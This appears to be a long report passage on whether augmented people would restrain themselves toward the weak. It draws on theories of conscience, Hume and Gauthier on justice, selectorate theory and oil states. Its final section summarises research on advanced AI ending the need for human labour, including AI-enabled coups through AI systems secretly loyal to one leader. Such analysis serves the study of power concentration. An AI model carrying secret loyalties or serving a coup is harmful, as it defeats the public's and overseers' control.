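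Boehm says that everyone except psychopaths has a working conscience, and that prehistoric bands probably identified psychopaths easily and killed them. But if bands did this reliably for 12,000 generations, psychopathy should be extremely rare. A simple inherited trait that began in half the population and reduced its carriers' descendants by only 0.1% each generation would fall to about six people in a million. Psychopathy may have survived because new mutations keep replacing the genes that bands removed, because selfish people do well when they are rare, or because many psychopaths never got caught. Boehm's theory can accommodate psychopathy, since he expects generous and selfish people to coexist in a stable balance, but psychopathy is not strong evidence for the theory.

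Psychopaths can often say what other people consider wrong, which shows that knowing a rule differs from caring about it. Psychopathy is less useful for deciding whether conscience is rooted in fear or sympathy, because psychopaths seem to have little of either.

Researchers can use computer models to test whether punishment would lead people to internalise norms. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) simulates people who decide whether to contribute to group efforts and whether to punish those who don't. At first they care only about material gains and losses, but under a wide range of conditions they evolve over generations to value obeying a norm for its own sake. Internalisation evolves much more easily when the norm is to punish free riders than when it is only to contribute. Most of the simulated people end up valuing norms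 moderately, but a few ignore them completely and a few make extreme sacrifices.

The model supports Boehm's claim that punishment encourages internalisation, although it is based on cooperation against nature and rival groups, which other theories also emphasise. It may also help explain why evolution would produce real attachment to rules as well as fear of breaking them. Gavrilets and Richerson suggest that internalisation simplified difficult decisions. A person who dislikes stealing does not have to work out the risks every time she sees unattended meat.

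### Why an origin in fear does not make conscience a form of fear

Biologists distinguish a trait's ultimate cause, the reason it spread, from its proximate cause, which produces the behaviour in a living individual. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but it still motivates people who use contraception. Similarly, honesty could have spread because bands killed thieves, while an honest person today refrains from theft because she would hate to hurt the owner.

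Wrangham says that someone who feels she must follow a rule need not be thinking about punishment, even unconsciously. On his hypothesis, she inherited the feeling from ancestors for whom conforming was safer.

The reason conscience evolved can still offer clues to how it works. A feeling that evolved to prevent punishment may respond to signs of an audience, as shame appears to. But selection can only shape responses to situations that arise, and no forager could be sure for decades that nobody would ever catch or punish him. Selection therefore could not have shaped conscience either to switch off in that situation or to keep working reliably.

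### Three meanings of "internalised"

*The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* quotes the sociologist John Finley Scott's remark that internalisation is a metaphor for something moving from outside the mind to inside it. The thing internalised could be an estimate of risk, a conditioned feeling or a concern for other people. All three can keep someone honest in ordinary life, but the ring would affect each differently.

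#### A risk calculator

A person might have learned only how others are likely to react to what she does. She would then follow the rules out of prudence and stop once she was confident that nobody could catch or punish her. Alexander's account of conscience is close to this, and so is Wrangham's statement that a person should obey a moral rule unless she can be confident of escaping the bad consequences of acting more selfishly.

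Even someone who weighs only her own gains and risks might be slow to use her freedom from social checks. Suppose that, for a forager, being executed was 1,000 times as bad as getting a stolen piece of meat was good. Theft would be worthwhile only if the chance of execution was below one in 1,000, and nobody could estimate such small risks by instinct. The safest approach was to refrain almost every time. An augmented person could estimate the risks much better, so she would lose this caution sooner than an ordinary ring-wearer would.

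The die-roll experiments suggest that few people are pure calculators, unless doubts about their anonymity kept many participants honest.

#### A conditioned feeling

Years of praise and blame might instead leave a person uneasy about breaking a rule, whatever she believes about the risk. Steven Byrnes, who studies human social drives partly to learn how to design safe AI, describes how this could happen. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he proposes that the brain has an innate "approval reward", which makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire think well of us and unpleasant when they think badly of us. Just imagining their reaction produces a weaker version of the feeling, and he guesses that people do this as often as 10,000 times a day.

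Byrnes thinks approval reward would discourage a woman from doing something her friend would dislike, even if she was certain he would never find out. He expects this at least in the short term, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which she got caught. He compares her to someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, who stays anxious despite knowing it can't get out. But he also gives reasons to expect people to break norms when they feel confident of getting away with it. The theory is speculative, since neuroscientists have not identified the brain cells he thinks are responsible.

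Guilt or shame might fade if wrongdoing never had bad consequences for the wrongdoer. Animals and people usually lose a conditioned fear after meeting the trigger many times without harm. Landers and Sznycer cite experiments in which conditioned social fears were unusually resistant to fading in this way, so guilt or shame might last for years, though nobody has tested whether they would survive decades of complete safety.

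Byrnes's account suggests other ways the feeling could weaken. Disapproval hurts less when it comes from someone who seems unimportant or hostile, and an augmented person might come to see most people as unimportant. A powerful person can also surround herself with flatterers, whose approval feels pleasant whatever she does. An augmented person might still care what other augmented people thought, so her restraint could depend heavily on whether she had any peers and what they admired.

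People can also lose their standards by gradually excusing their own behaviour. A model by Gavrilets, which *Modelling social norms* reviews, separates the discomfort of breaking one's own standard from the discomfort of other people's disapproval. A simplified version can describe a woman deciding how much to take beyond her fair share. Let x be what she takes, y the most she considers acceptable, and z the most she thinks others would accept. She chooses x to make this as large as possible:

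x − ½A(x − y)² − ½B(x − z)²

A measures how much her own standard matters to her, and B measures how much she minds disapproval. Suppose, with invented figures, that A = 0.1, B = 0.4, and y and z both start at 0, so everyone agrees she should take nothing extra. When others can see her, she takes 1/(A + B), or 2 units. When she is concealed, B falls to 0 and she takes y + 1/A, or 10 units.

In the model, her standard then moves towards what she has just done. If it moves by 5% of the gap each time, it rises by 0.5 units after every hidden act. After 20 acts she considers 10 units acceptable and takes 20, and both figures keep rising. Other people's example can limit the drift. If her standard also moves 5% of the way towards the conduct of people who take nothing extra, the standard levels off at 10 units. A woman with a much stronger standard (A = 10) would take only 0.1 units at first and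 0.2 after 20 hidden acts.

#### A settled concern

People may come to care about those a rule protects, or about fairness itself, and this concern can grow out of self-interest. Del Savio and Mameli suggest that foragers might first have opposed domination because it hurt them, then learned to regard it as wrong even when they had nothing to gain by resisting it. Byrnes proposes a separate "sympathy reward", which makes another person's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant, whether or not that person approves of us.

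Restraint that comes from concern for particular people should survive concealment, impunity and independence, because none of them reduces the harm to the victim. But such concern may not protect strangers, or prevent a fraud that costs each of a million people a penny. It could also lead an augmented person to override other people's choices for what she believed was their own good.

#### Mixed motives

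One person probably has all three kinds of restraint, in different proportions that may vary from rule to rule. *How we learn social norms* suggests that people may store a norm as a personal value, as a record of what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. A personal value might survive augmentation fairly well. An augmented person who no longer counted herself among the majority would be less influenced by what it does, and she would rarely need a default if she were seldom uncertain.

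Ordinary good behaviour cannot show which kind of restraint a person has, but behaviour over a long period of safety from sanction could reveal more. Someone who behaves well out of calculation should change as soon as she believes she is safe, a conditioned person should change slowly if at all, and a person with settled concern should not change. The Zurich students lied more on their second visit, which fits either calculation or a weakening of the conditioned feeling. Those who stayed honest both times may have had settled concern, but a conditioned feeling that takes years to fade would look the same after two visits.

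## Justice between parties of very unequal power

An augmented person with nothing to fear from ordinary people might still refrain from harming them because she thought she owed them justice. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argued that nobody owes justice to creatures too weak to resist.

### Hume's weak creatures

Hume imagines a species of rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would not be bound by justice towards them. They would own things only by our permission and would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us.

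Hume leads up to this case with several others in which he thinks justice lapses. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property. If people loved their neighbours as much as themselves, they would not need promises. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them afloat, whoever owns it. In each case the rules of justice lapse because they have stopped being useful. His argument about the weak creatures can be set out in the same way:

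- Premise 1: Justice is a set of conventions, mainly about property, and its only merit is that it is useful.
- Premise 2: A convention between two parties is useful only if each gains from the other's restraint.
- Premise 3: The strong gain nothing by restraining themselves towards creatures who cannot resist, since they can simply take what they want.
- Conclusion: Justice lapses between them, and only humanity remains.

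Premise 2 is the weakest. Property rules would be very useful to the weak creatures because their belongings would be safe. Hume can call such rules "totally useless" only by ignoring the creatures' interests, even though he says justice gets its merit from its usefulness to the public. His argument explains why the strong would probably never adopt the rules, but it does not show that they would be right to do without them.

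Whether the strong would have a duty to the weak is a separate question from whether they would have a motive to restrain themselves. A person can owe a debt she doesn't want to repay, or want to help someone she owes nothing. Hume denies that the strong would have a duty of justice, but he thinks they would still have a duty of humanity, and compassion would give them a motive to fulfil it.

The lords in Hume's example have impunity. Two paragraphs later he turns to independence and imagines humans who could each survive and reproduce alone and who never met. He says such a being would be "as much incapable of justice, as of social discourse and conversation", and would put himself first on every occasion. But Hume assumes that this being loves only himself, whereas an augmented person who stopped needing others as an adult would already have parents, friends and habits.

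### Disputed readings of the passage

Hume's weak creatures can obey orders, hand over possessions and resent their position, but Annette Baier (1980) points out in *Hume on Resentment* that they cannot make others feel the effects of that resentment. Hume therefore requires only a modest equality, in which the weaker party is strong enough to cause trouble. Baier adds that children have rights under laws they had no part in making, so creatures who cannot help make the rules might still benefit from them. She suggests reading Hume charitably, as warning that the weak cannot rely on the conventions of the strong to protect them. This is more plausible than his actual claim that the creatures could not have any rights.

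Baier thinks Hume was really considering relations between men and women. Hume mentions women after the passage, along with animals and the people he calls "barbarous Indians". Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, argues that the three examples show different degrees of exclusion. Animals are the only group Hume describes as plainly in the position of the weak creatures. He writes that Europeans' superiority "tempted us to imagine" that Indigenous people were in that position too, and that Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity towards them. He says women in many nations live in something like slavery, but can commonly break up the men's alliance and share their rights.

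On Limongi's reading of Hume, the boundaries of justice can widen as people live together and come to feel one another's resentment. Hume thought feelings pass from one person to another through sympathy, so any creature living among us could affect us at least a little. The strong can also be caught off guard, as in Hume's story elsewhere of Scythian women who found their husbands drunk, chained them up and put out their eyes. Limongi admits that Hume explicitly calls Europeans superior to Indigenous people, and that in Hume's account European men keep control of who gains rights.

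Limongi's reading explains the examples well but does not remove the difficulty. Women and Indigenous people had abilities similar to those of the people who dominated them, and could resist, but augmented people might really have the superiority that Europeans only imagined. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports Simon Hope's suggestion that Hume, by writing of another "species", ruled out so great an imbalance between humans. That would be true only while human abilities stayed within their present range. Brian Barry, whom Zagorac also cites, noted that humans would be the weak creatures if they met a species with much more advanced technology.

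### Big and Little

Gauthier's theory has a similar result, but without the duty of humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with two men, Big and Little. Each can either make one happy day for himself or give the other two. Big, who cares only about himself, can also make three happy days for himself by burning Little alive.

| What they do | Happy days for Big | Happy days for Little |
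|---|---|---|
| Each makes a day for himself | 1 | 1 |
| Each gives to the other | 2 | 2 |
| Little gives, and Big makes a day for himself | 3 | 0 |
| Big burns Little | 3 | 0, and he dies |

Gauthier holds that morality consists of the terms that self-interested people would agree to and then keep, and that nobody would agree to terms worse than he could get without an agreement. If Big could not burn Little, both men would gain by exchanging gifts. Since he can, a fair exchange would leave him with one day less than he would get by burning Little. Even if Little offered Big his two days and asked for nothing back, Big would only be indifferent between keeping him alive and killing him.

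Little's prospects depend on how useful he is to Big. Suppose his gift were worth only 1.1 days and burning him brought Big 1.2 days. Big would rather burn him than exchange gifts fairly, but he would do better by making Little serve him for nothing, which would bring 2.1 days. If Little had nothing to give, Big would burn him for any gain, however small.

Gauthier does have a rule that seems to forbid this, the Lockean proviso, named after John Locke. Roughly, people may not make others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Being worse off here means doing worse than if the other person had not existed. Without Little, Big would have had one happy day, so he cannot claim that he burns Little to avoid a loss. But the proviso binds only people who want to cooperate with each other. It is meant to stop them from using violence or theft to improve their starting position in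 the bargain. Big does not want a bargain with Little, so he has no reason to obey it.

The proviso can allow great harm even between people who want to cooperate. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Big and Little are stranded on an island that grows ten units of fruit. Big, who is faster, takes all of it, then beats Little until he plants a garden for him. Later he offers to stop the beatings if Little will keep working. The proviso rules out using the beatings as the starting point for this deal. Yet it seems to let Big keep all ten units, because he would have had them if Little had never existed. Under the same rule, an augmented person who could have farmed and mined a continent alone might claim all of it, and the people already living there would have to bargain with her for food.

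### Ordinary humans as the weak party

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain without any such proviso. The stronger party in the model is AI, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it take AI's place. The model can equally describe an augmented person dealing with everyone else.

Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get without an agreement. For the weaker party, this may be less than it had before the stronger one appeared. People who accept a bad deal to avoid losing their land gain from the deal, but they may wish they had never met the stronger party.

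Suppose ordinary people need a share x of all resources to be as well off as they were before the augmented person came along. Let θ be the fraction of her full output that she could produce without them, and γ the fraction that they could make her lose in a conflict. If she does not care about them, she will accept an agreement that leaves them better off than before only if

x < 1 − θ + γ

The term 1 − θ measures how much she needs them and falls to zero when she is fully independent. γ falls to zero when they can do nothing to hurt her, which is an extreme form of impunity. Suppose ordinary people need a quarter of all resources (x = 0.25). If θ is 0.6, then 1 − θ is 0.4, and they could get that much even if they couldn't hurt her. If θ rises to 0.9, 1 − θ falls to 0.1, so they must also be able to destroy more than 15% of her output. Even then, a good deal is possible but not guaranteed,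 because a skilled bargainer might get them to accept a worse one.

Once θ is 1 and γ is 0, only her concern for them can protect them. Let α be the weight she gives to their welfare and 1 − α the weight she gives to her own goals. Let κ be how much she could achieve for those goals with all the resources, and b the benefit to ordinary people of having the share they need. Leaving them that share costs her κx, so she will do it only if

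α ≥ κx/(κx + b)

If x is 0.1 and b is 1, α must be at least 0.5 when κ is 10, and about 0.99 when κ is 1,000. These figures depend on the units used to compare her goals with other people's welfare. But if more ability always lets her do more with each extra piece of land or unit of energy, then the more able she is, the more she must care about others to leave them alone.

That assumption may be false. Someone who wanted a comfortable house, a laboratory and good company would soon have no use for more land, and she would lose little by sparing other people. But someone who wanted to extend her life indefinitely or learn everything about physics might never have enough resources. Mohseni accepts that a strong party with no use for what the weak own could simply ignore them. If it wants their resources, it can harm them without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy.

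Mohseni compares the weak to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison shows that a long partnership does not necessarily protect the weaker partner once the stronger one no longer needs its help. It is imperfect, because the animals relied on their owners for food and breeding, whereas people can support themselves if they keep enough land.

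Ordinary people would be far less helpless against someone who had gained only 50 IQ points than Hume's creatures, who cannot resist at all. Even if she were enhanced well beyond that, they could still hurt her, refuse to work for her or move away, so by Hume's own reasoning she would have cause to respect their property.

### Rights that do not depend on power

Allen Buchanan calls views like Gauthier's "justice as reciprocity", because they give rights only to people who can contribute to cooperation or threaten to disrupt it. He contrasts them with subject-centred justice, in which a person's basic rights depend on her own traits, such as her needs or her ability to reason, and not on her usefulness to others.

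Martha Nussbaum makes a related criticism of the social contract tradition from Hobbes to John Rawls. As Limongi summarises her argument, the tradition assumes that the parties to the agreement are roughly equal, which leaves out animals, people with severe disabilities and the poorest nations. Nussbaum instead bases justice on the dignity of each creature and on what it needs to live well.

Rawls partly avoided the problem in his later work. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, explain that he counts a person as a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers", the ability to understand what justice requires and act on it, and the ability to form and pursue her own idea of a good life. Nussbaum thinks this still leaves out some people with severe cognitive disabilities. But ordinary adults would have full standing on both Rawls's view and Nussbaum's,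 however far augmented people surpassed them.

Everyday judgements about helpless people support subject-centred justice. Stealing from a baby's inheritance is unjust as well as unkind, even though the baby cannot retaliate. A defender of Hume might answer that relatives and courts can retaliate on the baby's behalf, or that everyone benefits from rules protecting the helpless because anyone may become helpless. But the theft seems just as unjust if the baby is an orphan nobody else knows about and the thief is certain she will never need such protection herself. This is a good reason to reject the claim that the strong owe the weak no justice.

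Buchanan also argues that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people organise their cooperation. Someone who cannot read may be valuable on a farm but nearly unemployable in an office. If augmented people designed an economy that only they could work in, they would be the reason nobody else could contribute, and it would be strange if this cancelled their duties to the people they had excluded.

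None of this gives Big a motive to act justly. Gauthier wanted a morality that would give even a completely selfish person reason to comply, so he had to tie duties to advantage. Subject-centred justice does not provide such a reason. Big wrongs Little under this account, but may not care.

Beliefs about duty could still affect the motives of people who want to do right. A child who learns that rights are a bargain for mutual benefit can conclude, if she later becomes strong enough, that the bargain no longer binds her. She would not have that excuse if she had learned that people have rights because they are people. No one knows whether this difference in teaching would still matter decades later in someone with great power.

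### Compassion and the habit of cooperation

Hume relied on people's humanity to protect the weak, and Zagorac doubts that it would be enough. In Hume's account, people can feel for any creature that suffers, but they mostly act for those close to them. Even friends and neighbours cannot demand most kind acts, though such acts make a person admirable. The "gentle usage" Hume describes also leaves the inequality in place and gives the weak no claim when their interests conflict with those of the strong.

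Compassion can be overbearing as well. Zagorac describes an example by Michael Ridge in which travellers with advanced technology find a planet facing ecological disaster. Its rational inhabitants could live just as well on another planet, but refuse to leave. The travellers, convinced that they are doing good, move them by force. Augmented people could do much the same to ordinary humans, perhaps by banning risky habits or choosing their leaders for them. They might be right about the risks. But compassion alone does not give people a right to decide for themselves, and that right matters most when someone kind and well informed disagrees with them.

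Gauthier suggested that people who cooperate out of self-interest, because it benefits them all, naturally come to care about one another, especially when they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. There is some truth in this, since people often stay loyal to old colleagues and teachers who can no longer do anything for them.

This hope is more reasonable for someone augmented in middle age than for a child who never needed ordinary people. It also depends on human psychology, which augmentation might change. And it applies only to people who had something to offer at the start. If Little was never useful to Big, the two never cooperated, and Big had no chance to grow fond of him.

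### Whether augmented people would have a higher moral status

Many philosophers think a person has more moral protection than a mouse because the person has greater mental capacities. If augmentation increased those capacities enough, augmented people might claim a higher moral status than everyone else, and with it a right to sacrifice ordinary people in some emergencies. On this view, they would owe ordinary people less because of their higher status, whereas Hume thought the strong owe the weak no justice because the weak cannot resist.

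Buchanan tentatively rejects the idea. He thinks that moral status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to give and respond to reasons, and that everyone who passes it has equal status. A professor, for example, has the same basic rights as someone who left school at 16. Critics ask why there should be only one threshold. If there is a step up from mice to people, there could be another from people to something greater. Jeff McMahan has taken this possibility seriously, since beings might one day exceed us by as much as we exceed other animals. *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could instead lower a person's moral status.

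Nicholas Agar thinks that beings of higher moral status are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, explains that Agar fears ordinary people would become more liable to permissible harm, meaning that others could, without wronging them, do things to them that would have wronged them before. Douglas has some sympathy with the view that such beings are possible, but argues that benefits could make up for this harm. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he adds that even if ordinary people lost some immunity, the distribution of immunity among all beings need not get worse. That may answer a complaint about overall fairness, but an ordinary person could still object that she herself is less safe.

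Buchanan's view seems more plausible for the kinds of augmentation people can foresee. Better memory or faster reasoning makes someone better at many tasks without making her a new kind of moral being. Equal status also would not require identical rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that if AI systems ever became persons, they and humans could have equal standing but quite different claims, because their needs and conditions of life would differ so much. The same could be true of ordinary and augmented people.

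Even if augmented people truly had a higher status, they would still have duties to those below them, just as humans' higher status does not entitle them to torture mice. The greater danger is that augmented people would decide in their own favour whether they had that status. The Europeans Hume describes convinced themselves, to their own benefit, that they stood as far above Indigenous people as above animals.

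## Mutual dependence as a restraint on rulers, and what would remove it

Augmented people who needed ordinary humans' help might still treat them tolerably well, even after deciding they owed them nothing. Political scientists have studied this kind of restraint in kings and dictators, who often have nothing to fear from the courts but cannot rule alone.

### Why tyrants need other people

A tyrant needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders, and workers to produce something he can tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments treat people well largely because of such needs. States built schools because they wanted skilled workers and extended political rights because they wanted motivated armies. Even tax collection relies mostly on people paying voluntarily.

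Soldiers and police restrain a ruler in two ways. If he antagonises them, or harms the people they come from, they can overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does. Each of them can also refuse an order.

But a ruler's need for people's work protects them only if they can refuse to do it. King Leopold II of Belgium, who ran the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, needed Congolese workers to collect rubber, and his soldiers forced them to do it through hostage-taking, mutilation and murder.

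### Selectorate theory

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) presents a theory of whom a ruler has to please. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of his essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it included almost every citizen, though each had only a tiny chance of becoming essential. Saddam Hussein let every adult Iraqi vote, but he needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

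The theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in office. They can spend money on private rewards for the coalition, such as bribes, business favours and protection from the law, or on public goods that benefit everyone, such as schools, courts and public health.

If a ruler hands out a budget of 1,000 as private rewards, each member of a coalition of 10 gets 100, but each member of a coalition of 500 gets only 2. A public good costs the same however many supporters benefit from it, so it becomes the cheaper way to please them as the coalition grows.

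A later version of the theory makes it possible to calculate the best mixture. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, the ruler provides g units of public goods at a price of p each, and gives each of the W members of his coalition a private reward of z. He therefore spends

pg + Wz

Each member values this package at √g + √z, so each extra unit of g or z adds less value than the one before. Members most prefer the package that spends W/(p + W) of the budget on public goods.

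The ruler rarely has to spend the whole budget. A rival can promise the coalition the best mixture that a budget of 1,000 can buy, but a supporter who defects to him may lose her place once he is secure. If S is the size of the selectorate, her chance of keeping her place is W/S. The table uses invented figures, with p = 100, S = 1,000 and supporters who care half as much about each period as about the one before.

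| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's best offer: spending on private rewards | 909 | 167 |
| Rival's best offer: spending on public goods | 91 | 833 |
| Defector's chance of a lasting place | 1% | 50% |
| Least the ruler must spend to keep his supporters | 271 | 828 |
| Public goods in that cheapest package | 0.07 units | 5.7 units |
| Left for the ruler | 729 | 172 |

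The ruler with the small coalition keeps more than four times as much for himself, and everyone outside the coalition gets about an eightieth of the public goods. His supporters stay loyal because they have so much to lose. A ruler who needed no supporters could keep the whole 1,000. The example holds the budget fixed. In the full model, public goods also make people more productive and raise tax revenue, which gives any ruler who lives on taxes another reason to provide them.

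On this theory a ruler's character matters little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that public spirit is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy, and that a ruler who could choose his own institutions would want a small coalition and a large selectorate. Leopold had a small coalition and a large one at the same time. In the Congo he depended on a small armed force, while in Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament, and he did nothing to the Belgians comparable to what he did to the Congolese. But he may also have cared less about Africans, so the contrast does not show that the coalitions fully explain the difference in treatment.

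### Tests of the theory

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested the theory across many countries in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and large coalitions seemed to predict almost every good outcome, from literacy to long life. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in these tests. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, so a test has to separate their effects. The book's tests controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not explain, and so attributed any effect the two shared to coalition size alone.

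When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, 28 of the book's 70 results lost statistical significance and five reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high. Larger coalitions were also associated with higher government spending in the book, but with lower spending in the corrected test.

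Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who originated the theory, accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. In their new tests, published in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

Part of the trouble was a crude measure of coalition size. It gave a country a point for each of four features, such as a civilian government or competitive parties, rather than counting supporters. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the concepts work at all in autocracies that have no formal rules for changing leaders or don't follow them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a better measure and compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type.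 It generally predicted government policy better than those indicators, even among autocracies alone.

Comparing districts within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing whole countries. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those where he needed more got better access to health care and electricity. Counting roads as a private reward is debatable, since anyone can usually drive on them.

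The theory's originators carried out all these later tests, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence. The results support a modest version of the theory, in which rulers who depend on more people tend to provide more for everyone, but not the very large effects in the original book. There has never been a ruler who needed almost nobody, so none of the evidence covers that case.

### Oil and rulers who do not need taxpayers

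Oil states come closest to removing rulers' dependence on their people. A government that sells oil abroad can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing its people much, so it has less reason to make them productive. Political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the harm this may do to growth, democracy and public services.

The best-known evidence comes from Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not, which suggests that the problem is income that requires little from the population. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: oil governments buy off discontent with low taxes and favours, they spend more on security forces,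 and oil wealth does not bring the education and varied jobs that help people demand a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because oil states may differ from other states in ways that predate the oil, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some of the results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to obstruct democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the money. This reply fits the theory well, since oil can free a ruler from depending on his people only once he controls the income from it. But it deserves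 some suspicion because it was offered after Haber and Menaldo's result, in defense of the earlier finding.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 study helps explain why oil would do more damage in some countries than in others. A free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive, but they also help them organise a revolt. A ruler who relies on taxes loses revenue if he suppresses these freedoms, while one who relies on oil or foreign aid loses much less. The study covered 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where unrest was rising and the coalition was as small as possible, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of the economy predicted a modest fall in these freedoms five years later, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Where coalitions were large, extra income had no significant effect.

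Oman and Equatorial Guinea are autocracies with similar oil wealth but very different results. Each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on the contrast. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money.

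Eibl and Hertog think the difference is that Oman's ruler faced a credible threat of revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, rebels were already fighting his army in the south. Once he had oil, he depended less on his people's labour, but they could still overthrow him, and he spent heavily on welfare. In this report's terms, he had considerable independence but not impunity.

Norway avoided the curse, even though its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the loss of democracy that usually followed oil discoveries. Norway also gets only about 30% of government revenue from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so it never stopped needing taxpayers. Still, its record suggests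 that restraint developed under dependence can last after some of that dependence is gone. Someone augmented at forty would be in a similar position, because she would have formed her habits while she still needed other people.

### How advanced AI could end the need for people

Oil rulers still need people to guard the wells, run the ports and staff the ministries. Several writers have recently argued that AI able to do all human work would remove this need too.

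Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse. Governments and companies that earned their money from AI would gain nothing by educating or employing people, so they would tend to stop. Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse because AI keeps improving, cannot run out, and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. Oman's escape from the resource curse might also be impossible to repeat, since a government with good enough surveillance and armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt. They conclude that escaping the intelligence curse probably requires democracy.

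Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen slowly, without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. Each company would replace workers to keep up with its competitors, and each state would automate its army and offices to keep up with its rivals. People could still vote, but they would lose the influence that comes from being needed. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even AI that faithfully obeyed its owners would not prevent this loss of influence, because the owners would face the same competitive pressures.

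*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade many soldiers and officials to help, or at least not to interfere. An automated army would remove this obstacle if its makers had trained it to obey one leader rather than the law. An AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems that a government later bought, or keep the most powerful planning and hacking systems for itself.

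Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a broader account. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Projects of that size need the consent of many people, but they would not if AI did the work. Hadshar expects power to become concentrated through a mixture of outright seizures, enormous wealth and damage to the public's ability to understand what is going on. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where automated systems run by technology companies help choose the candidates and most people are content because the state pays them well.

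Hadshar also describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take from a person, though she grants that people can be locked up. Forced labour in the Congo shows that this view is too optimistic. But forced labour needs guards, and guards can refuse orders. If machines did the guarding while people still did the work, most people might be worse off than if machines did both.

All these forecasts could be wrong. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might stay spread out: AI might improve less than expected, competition might give everyone access to similar systems, and those who now hold power, including voters, will fight to keep it. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument that humans wouldn't keep owning the machines and live well on the proceeds. The claim that governments treat people well because they need them is also partly a guess about history. Ideas about rights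 may have mattered as much as the need for soldiers and taxes, and the two are hard to separate because they developed together.

### What greater intelligence could replace

An augmented person differs from the owner of a large AI workforce because she is only one person. The table compares what each could do without human help.

| What a ruler needs people for | A much more intelligent person working alone | The owner of capable, obedient machines |
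|---|---|---|
| Advice, planning and research | Could do much of it herself | Could do without people |
| Persuading supporters and dividing opponents | Could do it better, but only with so many people a day | Could do it with everyone at once |
| Officials to apply rules to millions of cases | Would still need them | Could do without them |
| Soldiers and police | Would still need them | Could do without them, given drones or robots |
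| Food, energy and manufactured goods | Would still need workers | Could do without workers, given robots |

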